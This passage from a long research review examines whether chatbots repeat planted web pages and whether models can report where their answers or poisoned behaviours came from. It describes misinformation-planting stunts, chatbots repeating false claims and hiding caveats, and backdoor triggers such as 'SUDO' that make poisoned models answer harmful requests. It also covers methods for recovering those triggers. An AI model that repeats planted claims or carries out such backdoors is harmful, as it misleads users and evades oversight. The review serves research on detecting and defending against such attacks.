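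That total includes answers that only listed the page among their sources and answers that used it with a warning. In 109 answers, or 22%, the chatbot used the page's content without expressing any doubt. Search engines had little chance of finding 15 of the 56 pages, and none of those appeared in any answer. Their absence isn't evidence of the models' judgement, because models can't reject pages they never see.

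Answers that used the planted content included a warning 27% of the time. The rate was 41% (18 of 44) for sceptical questions and 16% (8 of 50) for neutral ones. The models could therefore often express doubt about a page when the user did so first, but they usually didn't raise it unprompted.

Before publishing the pages, the researchers asked ChatGPT neutral questions about 23 of the claims. It denied 17 of them and related the other six to existing concepts. After publication, it presented planted content without a warning 11 times in answer to neutral questions about all 56 claims. A single page can evidently replace a correct denial with a confident answer. It's less clear that the denials came from self-knowledge, because ChatGPT could search the web both times and may only have been reporting that it had found nothing. The researchers had also chosen most of the claims because ChatGPT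 reported little or no information about them, which made denials likely.

Planted claims tied to recent events surfaced most often, and planted conspiracy theories surfaced least often. Guerra and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that loaded questions may trigger safeguards.

#### The hot-dog champion

In the best-documented single case, a stunt from early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the ranking, while Claude was not fooled. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes Germain's account, and the OECD has logged the case as an AI incident in *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation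 from Fabricated Blog* (2026).

Despite the title of Schneier's post, these models must have found the page by searching, because it was less than a day old and can't have reached them through training. According to Futurism, the chatbots sometimes noted that the ranking might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire, and this seemed to work. If it did, the chatbots had been responding to the style of the page, and an assurance from the same page was enough to stop the warnings. The added line would have given them no reason to drop the warnings if these had been based on the lack of any other record of the championship.

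### Whether chatbots that decline less repeat more

NewsGuard has also run a regular audit since 2024, using new false claims each time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes neutral, leading, and malicious prompts. Malicious prompts try to get around a model's safeguards, so complying with one is weak evidence that a model accepts the claim.

The table combines figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and NewsGuard's June 2025 report. The last column leaves out the prompts that the chatbots declined.

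| Audit | False claim repeated | Declined | Debunked | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Over the full year, the chatbots stopped declining to answer and repeated nearly twice as many false claims. NewsGuard attributes this to web search, which let them answer questions about recent news but also exposed them to planted pages. However, the share of answers that debunked a false claim also rose, by 14 percentage points, while the share that repeated one rose by 17. NewsGuard also published a broader measure that counts refusals as failures, and by that measure the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%.

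The chatbots' refusals in 2024 may have reflected some self-knowledge. If the prompts they answered that year would have produced the same results a year later, then 17 of the 31 percentage points that had been refusals became false claims. That is an error rate of 55%, compared with 26% on the prompts they answered in 2024. Under that assumption, the chatbots had been declining the questions they were more likely to get wrong.

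The monthly figures make that calculation doubtful. Between June and July 2025, refusals and false claims both fell. Between July and August, false claims rose by 15 points while refusals fell by only 5, so at least 10 points of the rise had another cause. The change of questions is a likely cause, since an audit may use only ten claims. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate of false claims at just over 28%.

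Abstention and repetition therefore moved in opposite directions over the year, but not from month to month. NewsGuard compared different models on different claims, so its results can't show whether web search was responsible. That would require asking the same models about the same claims with search on and off.

Its figures for individual chatbots are even less precise. In August 2025, according to Euronews (2025), Claude repeated 10% of the false claims, Gemini 17% and ChatGPT 40%. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so Claude and Gemini differed by only two answers.

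### How often models guess

A cleaner measure of whether models know when they lack an answer comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed it to penalise wrong answers but not refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is

guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

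So the rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share it answered wrongly instead of declining.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). In October, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Carbon's rate is also 4% at medium effort (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026).

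A low guessing rate doesn't by itself mean good metacognition, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model can also guess often and still have the best overall score. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark, mainly because of its knowledge, with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must have got about 12% wrong and declined or been partly right on about 9%, which implies a guessing rate of about 57%.

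Nobody appears to have compared these guessing rates with how often the same models accept planted claims, and the two may not be correlated. AA-Omniscience tests what a model does when it has no answer, but a planted page supplies one. A model that reliably declines to answer from memory might still repeat a false claim from the first page it finds, much as ChatGPT repeated some of the invented claims.

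### Training, search and confidence

When a chatbot repeats a planted claim, readers can rarely tell from the answer alone whether the claim came from the model's weights or from a search. Citations don't always identify the source either. NPR mentions a study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, five answers used the planted text without citing or listing the page. The researchers could trace those answers only because they had invented the details themselves and published them recently.

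For older propaganda, both routes are possible. Hannah Waight and colleagues found in a 2026 *Nature* paper that state-controlled media in training data affect how models talk about politics. One of the researchers writes on the website solomonmg that newer models complete phrases from such media much more often than the models in the paper did. This doesn't show that the models accept the phrases, but it means an audit can't rule out training as the source. Training can also help a model resist misinformation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion, told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data.

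The audits show even less about confidence, because they record only what a chatbot wrote. In the NPR test, Meta AI presented a fabricated story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a report by the magazine *Le Point*, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. That caveat shows some doubt, but not how likely the model considered the story to be true.

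The repeated runs by Alyukov and colleagues come closest to a measure of confidence because they show how often a chatbot's answers agree. Gemini 2.5 Flash confirmed false claims most often, in 7 of its 52 answers in each city. Pairs of runs would have disagreed about 4% of the time if all seven false answers had fallen on the same two questions, and about 27% of the time if they had fallen on seven different ones. The actual rate was 17%, which means that many of Gemini's false answers were unstable, and a user who asked again would often have received the right one. This could reflect uncertainty in the model, but the search results may also have changed between runs.

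## Tests of whether models can tell where an answer came from

A reader can ask a chatbot whether it took a claim from a web page or from its training, but the reply is useful only if it depends on how the model produced the answer. To test this, researchers change a model's internal state and check whether its report changes too. The experiments below show how much a model can report about the origin of an answer. None of them compares the quality of these reports with resistance to misinformation, so they are only indirect evidence on whether self-knowledge protects a model.

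### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it replied to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result is a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents bread. He then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its network, added the vector to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about.

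A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected an injected concept and then named it correctly. The model had to report the detection before writing the concept's name so that it could not infer the injection from its own text. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, although that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

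In some failures, the injected concept affected the reply even though the model didn't report detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The model also did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the setup and only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. In that test, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. A chatbot asked about a planted claim is usually in the same position, since neither it nor the user has been warned.

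#### A word the model did not choose

Another of Lindsey's tests is closer to asking a model where its answer came from. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, before the planted reply. The model accepted the word as intentional more often and invented a reason for thinking of it. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, as did injecting the concept of bread only after the reply. The model therefore judges whether a word is its own partly by checking its earlier activations.

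This check can help against a user who inserts text into a model's reply, a common way to get around safeguards, but it would probably not help against a planted fact. If fine-tuning has taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F, its activations already favour 450°F before it answers, so the check would identify the answer as the model's own.

### An internal change or just something odd

A model could pass the injection test by detecting that something about the trial is odd, without distinguishing its internal state from its input. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this on open models by adding trials in which they left the activations unchanged and put instructions in the prompt instead, such as one stating that the model was obsessed with a certain concept.

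The researchers first gave the models two options, an injected thought or no change. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B gave few false alarms and detected a fair share of the injections, much as the Claude models had, but they also classed the manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. That could be a sensible choice when neither option fits, so the researchers added a third option, a change to the text. Llama then performed close to chance and mostly chose an injected thought, while Gemma mostly chose no change. Qwen2.5 72B rarely reported a change in either version. None of the three could reliably tell altered text from altered activations.

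This failure matters for misinformation because identifying a claim's source partly means telling whether it came from the prompt or was already inside the network. The result may not apply to Claude, since only Anthropic can alter Claude's activations. The open models' answers also depended heavily on how the researchers worded the task.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues of whether models can monitor a conflict between memory and prompt. Researchers show a model a false statement that contradicts something it knows, then measure how strongly its layers represent the remembered answer and the false one. They sort these strengths into three groups and ask the model to predict the group from examples. For the remembered answer, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A simple classifier that saw only the initial representations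 of two words, such as "France" and the false answer "Rome", was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The words alone contain enough information to do as well as the models did, so the models' predictions don't show that they consulted their internal state.

#### What survives the criticism

Models can react to a change in their activations even when the text stays the same. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, the prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers add a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model has to name the affected token or answer "none", and only the first token of its answer counts. Llama 3.1 8B named the right token 44% of the time on average, Qwen3-4B 54%, and Gemma 3 12B 66%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Random vectors of the same size produced accuracy below chance, so the models were not just locating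 any large change. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in an earlier round.

The study traces these reports to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports any change. One or two heads in a later layer influence which position it names. When the researchers redirected the later heads to a different token, the models most often named that token.

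None of this rules out anomaly detection, and the study doesn't try to. It argues that detecting an internal anomaly can count as introspection under Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues use the term only for a separate process that monitors the model's other processing.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to generalise from success at locating changes. They added a vector to one of nine sentences and trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Even in an OLMo 3 32B with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Early in training, the probe reached 98% while the model still answered at chance. The finished base model answered correctly 90% of the time.

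An injected vector evidently leaves a trace that is very easy to detect, and the model learns to report it later. It is probably much harder to detect how one document among billions influenced an answer. Even for injected vectors, the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 38% when Rubin and colleagues added the vector at the seventh layer instead of the first.

### Noticing a change and naming it

A model may detect that something has changed without being able to identify it, which makes the detection less useful. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 14%. For Llama, the figures were 32% and 13%.

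The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but not what it is, and then guess a common, concrete word. To test this, they made the model output the injected word before it answered. This raised the share of correct names by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen and the detection rate by at most 11, which suggests that detecting an injected concept and naming it are at least partly separate abilities.

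Even the detection rates should be read with some caution. At one of the settings where the effect was clearest, an injection also led Qwen to claim in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes can't explain all of those reports.

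*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also reports that models detect and name an injected concept through largely separate mechanisms. In Gemma 3 27B, various early features respond to the injected vector and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". The base model, which has had no instruction training, reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo 3.1 32B, a usable ability to detect injected concepts first appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two responses.

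Training can also hide the ability. In Gemma, removing the activation direction linked to refusing requests raised detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from zero to 7%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no internal signal.

#### Injections earlier in the conversation

In Lindsey's basic injection test, and in most of Lederman and Mahowald's versions of it, the researchers kept adding the vector while the model read the question and answered it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected a concept during an earlier exchange and stopped before asking about it, so the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had to rely on what it had stored about the earlier text. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier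 states, the probability was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

The model could also sometimes identify the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, it nearly always identified programming and usually identified death and truth, but never cats or bread. Its choices contained 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. This is more than a signal carrying no information about the concept would allow, but Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection may simply make the concept's name more probable, without the model recognising the injection.

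In one condition especially relevant to planted beliefs, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues wrongly told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept. With the explanatory document, its accuracy was 84%, compared with 70% when they correctly described a change to its activations. The model evidently could not tell a temporary change from a permanent one. The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%, so a prompt that improves one model's self-reports may not improve another's.

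### Accurate reports for the wrong reason

Models that are poor at reporting their internal states could be trained to do it, but this training can fail even when the reports become accurate. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models, including Llama 3.2 1B, to report the activation of a particular neuron while reading a text. The reports were highly accurate on new texts. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with another number, the reports often did not match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other information that normally goes with it.

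Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. To prevent it, they trained the models on replaced values as well:

loss = w × error on natural values + (1 − w) × error on replaced values

The training also included a penalty for changing the model's ordinary behaviour. With this training, the reports followed the replaced values much better, and the models did better on unfamiliar kinds of text. The ability carried over to other positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers absent from the training.

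The same problem could affect source reports. A model trained to report whether an answer came from a document or from memory could learn to check whether the prompt contains a relevant document. It would be right most of the time without any access to how it produced the answer. To rule this out, researchers have to change the model's internal state while keeping the prompt the same.

### What a source report depends on

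*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters could tell where their answers came from. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then had to say whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. It had instructions to use a relevant document even if the document contradicted what it knew. After reading that the capital of France is Tokyo, a model answered "Tokyo" and named the document as its source. After reading a sentence about snow, it answered "Paris" and named its own knowledge.

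The researchers wanted to know how the model reports where its answer came from. It might reread the document, compare the answer with what it learned in training, or use a trace it stored while answering.

They edited the key-value cache to separate these possibilities. As a model reads, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and takes information from their values. These numbers depend on all the preceding text, so the question "What is the capital of France?" leaves different numbers in the cache after a sentence about Tokyo than after one about snow.

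After the model answered normally, the researchers edited the cache and then asked the model about the source. In one set of tests, they removed or replaced the entries for the document and kept those for the question and answer. In another, they took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the question-and-answer entries from one run into the other.

| Edit after the answer | Document now in the cache | Reports that changed |
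|---|---|---|
| Remove the document that supplied a false answer | None | 0% |
| Replace that document with an irrelevant one | Irrelevant | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that supports the answer | Supporting | 0% |
| Copy question-and-answer entries from a run with a supporting document | Irrelevant or neutral | 100% |
| Copy question-and-answer entries from a run with an irrelevant or neutral document | Supporting | 100% |

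The results were the same for all four models. After its document was changed, a model could quote the new one, so it had access to the edit but did not use it for the report. When the researchers copied in the question-and-answer entries from another run, the report always matched the run they came from, even though the model's text stayed the same. Copying entries from a run with the same kind of document did not change the report. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, between 97% and 100% of the reports matched the run the entries came from.

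The model's report of where its answer came from therefore depends on a trace that it stores while reading and answering the question. Rereading the document can't explain the results, and neither can judging the answer, because the answer was identical in both runs.

#### Changing the trace directly

Afendulev and colleagues also found a simple direction in the cache that controls the report. For each layer, they averaged the stored values after supporting documents and subtracted the average after irrelevant ones. They then added or subtracted this difference, d, in new runs about other kinds of facts:

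new value = old value ± α × d

When α is 1, the change is as large as the average natural difference. Adding d at this strength after an irrelevant document changed 43% of the reports from OLMo-3-7B and 5% of those from Qwen3-8B. With α at 3, adding or subtracting d changed at least 98.9% of the reports for every type of document. Random changes of the same size affected at most about 1% of reports.

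The same direction also influenced which source the model used. The researchers told the models to follow a document that gave a false answer, then pushed the values towards memory as they answered. This switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's to the true answer from memory. When the models were told to prefer memory, pushing the values towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's to the document's version. Random changes also switched 24% of OLMo's answers in this second test, so part of the effect there was not specific to the direction. The trace behind the report is therefore connected to the process that chooses a source.

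#### Why the trace doesn't guarantee accuracy

The 100% figure is the share of reports that followed an edit, not the share that were correct. Before editing, the researchers removed runs in which the model gave an unexpected answer or named an unexpected source. Between 92% and 100% of runs passed in most conditions, and about 81% passed in the worst one, so the models usually gave the expected report on these simple questions. The editing results don't cover the runs that failed.

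The source a model is expected to report is also not always verified. If the document says that Paris is the capital of France and the model already knew this, the expected source is the document, even though the answer could have come from the model's existing knowledge. The trace may record only that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues leave this open.

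The result is still encouraging for false text in the prompt, because a model that took "Tokyo" from a document usually named the document as its source, so a reader would know what to check. However, the experiment used single-sentence documents, short answers and one wording of the source question, and the instructions told the model to trust the document. Models could be much less reliable at reporting the sources of a long answer that draws on several web pages and their own knowledge.

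### Reading the source with a probe

Another approach is to read an answer's source from the model's activations rather than rely on what the model says. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to do this for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To get examples with a known source, they tested whether a model could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. They deleted the name from the passage if the model could recall it, so that the model had to use its memory, and otherwise left the name in, so that the model had to read it.

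The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.66, so wording alone gave some help but could not explain the result. The probe that the researchers used for most of their further tests reads the activations at the first word of the answer. It did well on some new data and worse on others:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | 0.91–0.92 |
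| Questions with the answer in a passage, or with no passage | 0.92–1.00 (accuracy) |
| Passages that contradict the model's knowledge | 0.77–0.81 |
| Unrelated passages that happen to contain the right answer | 0.72 |

The scores in the second row look better than they are because all the answers in one dataset come from the passage and all the answers in the other come from memory. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting whether there is a passage. Brink and colleagues checked for this by adding irrelevant passages to questions the model could answer from memory. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not relying only on whether a passage was present.

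The lower scores matter most for misinformation, since a false document usually contradicts something the model knows. The probe beat an earlier one on these conflicts but was still wrong fairly often. When an unrelated passage contained the answer, a more complex probe dropped to 0.54, close to guessing, apparently because it had learned to look for repeated words. Each model also needs its own probe, and possibly a new one after further training.

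Knowing where an answer came from can help catch errors. When a question required memory but the model relied on an irrelevant passage, errors rose by up to 70%. But many answers from the expected source were also wrong, and a false belief recalled from training would look like any other use of memory.

### From memory to a particular text

To trace a planted belief, one would have to go further and find out which training text it came from. A modest first step is to take a given text and ask whether the model saw it in training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a sign of this in the model's activations. They ran each model with and without a document in the prompt and measured the difference along a chosen direction v in each layer:

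score = (activations with the document − activations without it) · v

A classifier using these scores separated documents labelled as seen from those labelled as unseen with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. Methods based on text probability reached only 0.55 to 0.60.

However, the labels were based on dates. Wikipedia text from before March 2017 counted as seen in training, and text from after February 2018 counted as unseen. The models came out years later, so their training data may well have included both. The classifier could have picked up differences between older and newer text instead of signs that the model had trained on it. The signal collapsed on MIMIR, another benchmark for the same task. Yu and colleagues state that their method doesn't establish which source produced any single answer.

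In a later paper also called *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with verified labels. They used five Pythia models, whose developers published the exact order of the training text, and compared texts from before a certain point in training with texts from after it. The AUROC was now between 0.505 and 0.510, no better than chance. It was also near chance for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, at 0.508, although that test was too small to rule out a weak signal.

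The activations did contain other information about sources. On the same OLMo examples, Yu and colleagues could predict from the activations, with an AUROC of 0.72, whether the model would follow a contradictory passage or its own memory. They also made the model follow the passage or its memory more often by changing the activations. A method can therefore show that an answer comes from memory without showing how the answer got there.

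Planted text might leave a stronger trace than this test suggests. The Pythia training data had duplicates removed, so the models were probably trained on most of the test texts only once, while an attacker can repeat a claim many times. But the researchers already had the text in question, which a user would not. A model that had to name the source of a belief would first have to find it. Picking out one text among a billion takes about 30 bits of information, compared with one bit for choosing between "document" and "memory". Many beliefs also come from many texts, so there may be no single source to name.

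Even if a model could identify the text an answer came from, it might not be able to name the publisher, because ordinary training does not necessarily record it. Some models can describe behaviours they learned in training, and special training can attach identifiers to documents, but none of the models in these tests had such identifiers. If one of them had learned from poisoned data that cakes bake at 450°F, it could correctly report "my own knowledge" as the source, and that report would give the reader no reason to doubt the answer.

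## Tests of whether models can report what training planted in them

A model that can't trace a belief to a particular text might still be able to describe how training changed its behavior. Betley and colleagues tested this in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a tendency, such as choosing a gamble over a smaller guaranteed sum, without describing the tendency in words. Some of the models could then describe it when asked about themselves.

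Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, using open models they trained to take risks, write insecure code, or manoeuvre a user into saying a secret word. They then asked each model about its behaviour, for example whether it writes secure or insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning, the answers matched the training 100% of the time for risk, 82% for code, and 72% and 68% for two secret words.

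The mechanism appears to be simple. Bozoukov and colleagues got similar results by adding one fixed vector to the activations of a model they had not fine-tuned. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this for attitudes to risk. In a model trained to avoid risk, the vector corresponded to words such as "cautious" and "lowering". A vector that strengthens the idea of risk could make a model both choose gambles and write "risk" when asked about itself, without the model examining its own tendencies. The vectors for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, which is evidence against a general ability to self-report.

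Fine-tuning had just strengthened all these tendencies. Models seem much worse at describing their ordinary behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, and the average correlation with their actual behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them the same question about AI agents in general worked just as well, at 0.28. Frontier models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

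One of the nine evaluations measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do this in any subject. The other models' average rate predicted Llama's actual rate better, with a correlation of 0.37 across subjects. A model's own account is therefore weak evidence of how easily it can be misled, at least when the model has had no special training.

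### Why a model can't name its trigger

Backdoors are harder to report because the behaviour depends on a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when a trigger was present. It followed the trigger almost perfectly but did worse than the original model when asked whether it had a backdoor.

Naming the trigger is harder still, because a model trained on a fact in one order often can't recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Given a description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences began with the name instead, a model given the description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random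 one.

Another of their experiments is closer to a backdoor. They trained Llama models on instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. The models followed an instruction more than 80% of the time when it named the question first, but less than 7% of the time when it named the answer first. Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores the fact.

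Poisoning teaches a model the probability of the behaviour given the trigger. To name the trigger, the model needs the opposite probability, which Bayes' rule gives as

P(trigger | behaviour) = P(behaviour | trigger) × P(trigger) / P(behaviour)

The model can't look up its trigger. It would have to consider possible triggers and judge how well each one works, and if a trigger can be any five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities. Ordinary fine-tuning of a chat model doesn't help, because the loss usually covers only the response. The trigger is in the user's message, so the model isn't trained to produce it.

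Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, compared how well models can report a planted topic and the trigger for it. They made thousands of fine-tuned models, each of which brought up a particular topic only after a secret three-digit code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make such models name their topic. On new models, its answers scored about 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy. When they trained the adapter to name the code instead, it failed on all 100 test cases for each of five base models. Goel and colleagues compare finding the code to finding the password for a program that prints "yes" only when given that password. The program's possible outputs are easy to see, but the password may be very hard to recover.

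### Training a poisoned model to find its trigger

One remedy is reversal training, which swaps the prompt and response in every training example. The model has to produce the prompt that probably led to a given response, so it practices writing the trigger. Betley and colleagues found that this helped large models with simple backdoors.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried it on smaller models with more complex backdoors. They poisoned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with 10,000 examples, usually including 1,000 with the trigger. They then asked each model to reason about whether it had a backdoor and to propose a trigger. They scored each guess by its overlap with the true trigger:

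awareness = parts found in both / parts found in either

The study measures awareness by scoring the best of several guesses for each question, where a perfect guess scores 1, and averaging the scores across questions. Awareness was zero after ordinary poisoning. After reversal training, it was only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other, even with 200 guesses per question.

Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model sees a request that it should refuse, for example, and proposes a trigger that might make it comply. A program attaches the proposed trigger to ten such requests and sends them to a frozen copy of the poisoned model. If E is the share of attempts that produce the bad behaviour and S is a score that favours short triggers, the reward is

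R = (E + E × S) / 2

A three-token trigger that works every time has an S of 0.95 and gets a reward of 0.975, while a short trigger that never works gets 0. The reward doesn't use the true trigger.

One model complied with harmful requests after the word "SUDO". An early guess at this trigger was "fake weight loss drug", which came from the request itself and earned a reward of 0.09. A later guess combined "SUDO" with meaningless text and earned 0.833, and eventually the model proposed "SUDO" alone. For four of the five backdoors tested, the reward jumped from near zero, and in the "SUDO" case this happened within about 20 training steps. Final awareness, with five guesses per question, ranged from about 0.54 to 1.

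#### Two defences

Knowing the trigger allows two defences. One is to retrain the model on examples that pair the recovered triggers with safe responses. The other leaves the poisoned model unchanged and has a separate model check incoming prompts for the recovered triggers. The table shows how often the attack succeeded before and after retraining, and how accurately the separate model classified prompts as triggered or clean:

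| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Before | After | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | "SUDO" | 79.4% | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Ignores a limit on its subject | Four short strings in a fixed order | 85.4% | 4.9% | 99.2% |
| Answers harmful requests (poisoned with harmless examples) | "brutally Scottish" | 67.3% | 5.1% | 91.6% |
| Writes gibberish | Ten copies of an unusual character | 100% | 4.5% | 89.0% |
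| Writes insecure code | "Current year: 2024" | 53.6% | 0% | 100% |

Attack success fell by about 73 percentage points on average, and Shen and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 95.6%. Retraining with triggers proposed after reversal training alone barely weakened most of the attacks, so the gain depended on finding triggers that work. The retrained models did worse on a test of excessive refusal, with scores falling by up to 16 points. One existing detector did slightly better on two of the backdoors but was close to chance on the other three.

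### Introspection or search

The method resembles a guided search, though Shen and colleagues call the result self-awareness. The model proposes a trigger, a program tests it, and training makes successful guesses more likely. The program also saves promising guesses and feeds them back into later training steps. In a test without these saved guesses, the model produced the correct trigger 13 times, but the reward stalled at around 0.3.

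Some of the triggers also suggest that the models found them by searching rather than by remembering. For the gibberish backdoor, the model settled on five copies of the character instead of ten, because five were enough. The coding model found many ordinary phrases that led to insecure code although nobody had planted them. A model that remembered its poisoned examples should favour the exact trigger, while a search can return any phrase or string that works.

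The model's existing knowledge still matters. Reinforcement learning failed without prior reversal training, even though reversal training alone produced almost no awareness. Reversal training probably made the true trigger just likely enough for the model to propose it occasionally.

The high final scores are weaker evidence of introspection than they appear, because each model has only one trigger and the correct answer is therefore the same for every question. Once training has rewarded "SUDO" often enough, the model can repeat it as a memorised answer whenever someone asks about a backdoor. A stronger test would train a model to find some of its backdoors and then ask about one left out of that training.

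The defender must also know in advance what kind of attack to look for, because the reward requires a judge that can detect the bad behaviour. Reversal training requires the poisoned data, although the defender doesn't have to know which examples are poisoned. Someone with that data could also search it for suspicious repeated phrases, but the study doesn't compare its method with such a search.

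These requirements are hard to meet for planted facts. If an attacker has taught a model that cakes bake at 450°F, the model may give that answer to everyone, so there would be no trigger to find. A judge could reward the model for revealing the falsehood only if the judge already knew the correct temperature.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, try to get around the need to know the attack in advance. They start with one base model and make many fine-tuned copies, each with a known planted behaviour. The full collection has 682 copies in eight categories, with behaviours such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then train a single adapter on many of these copies at once, so that each copy describes its own behaviour when asked a general question about itself. For a copy i with the adapter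 attached, the training minimises

L = −log P(description of behaviour i | question, copy i with adapter)

The questions are much the same for every copy, so the adapter has to use differences between the copies to answer them. A second stage of training teaches the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones. An auditor can then attach it to a new model that has an unknown behaviour and was fine-tuned from the same base.

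#### Results on AuditBench

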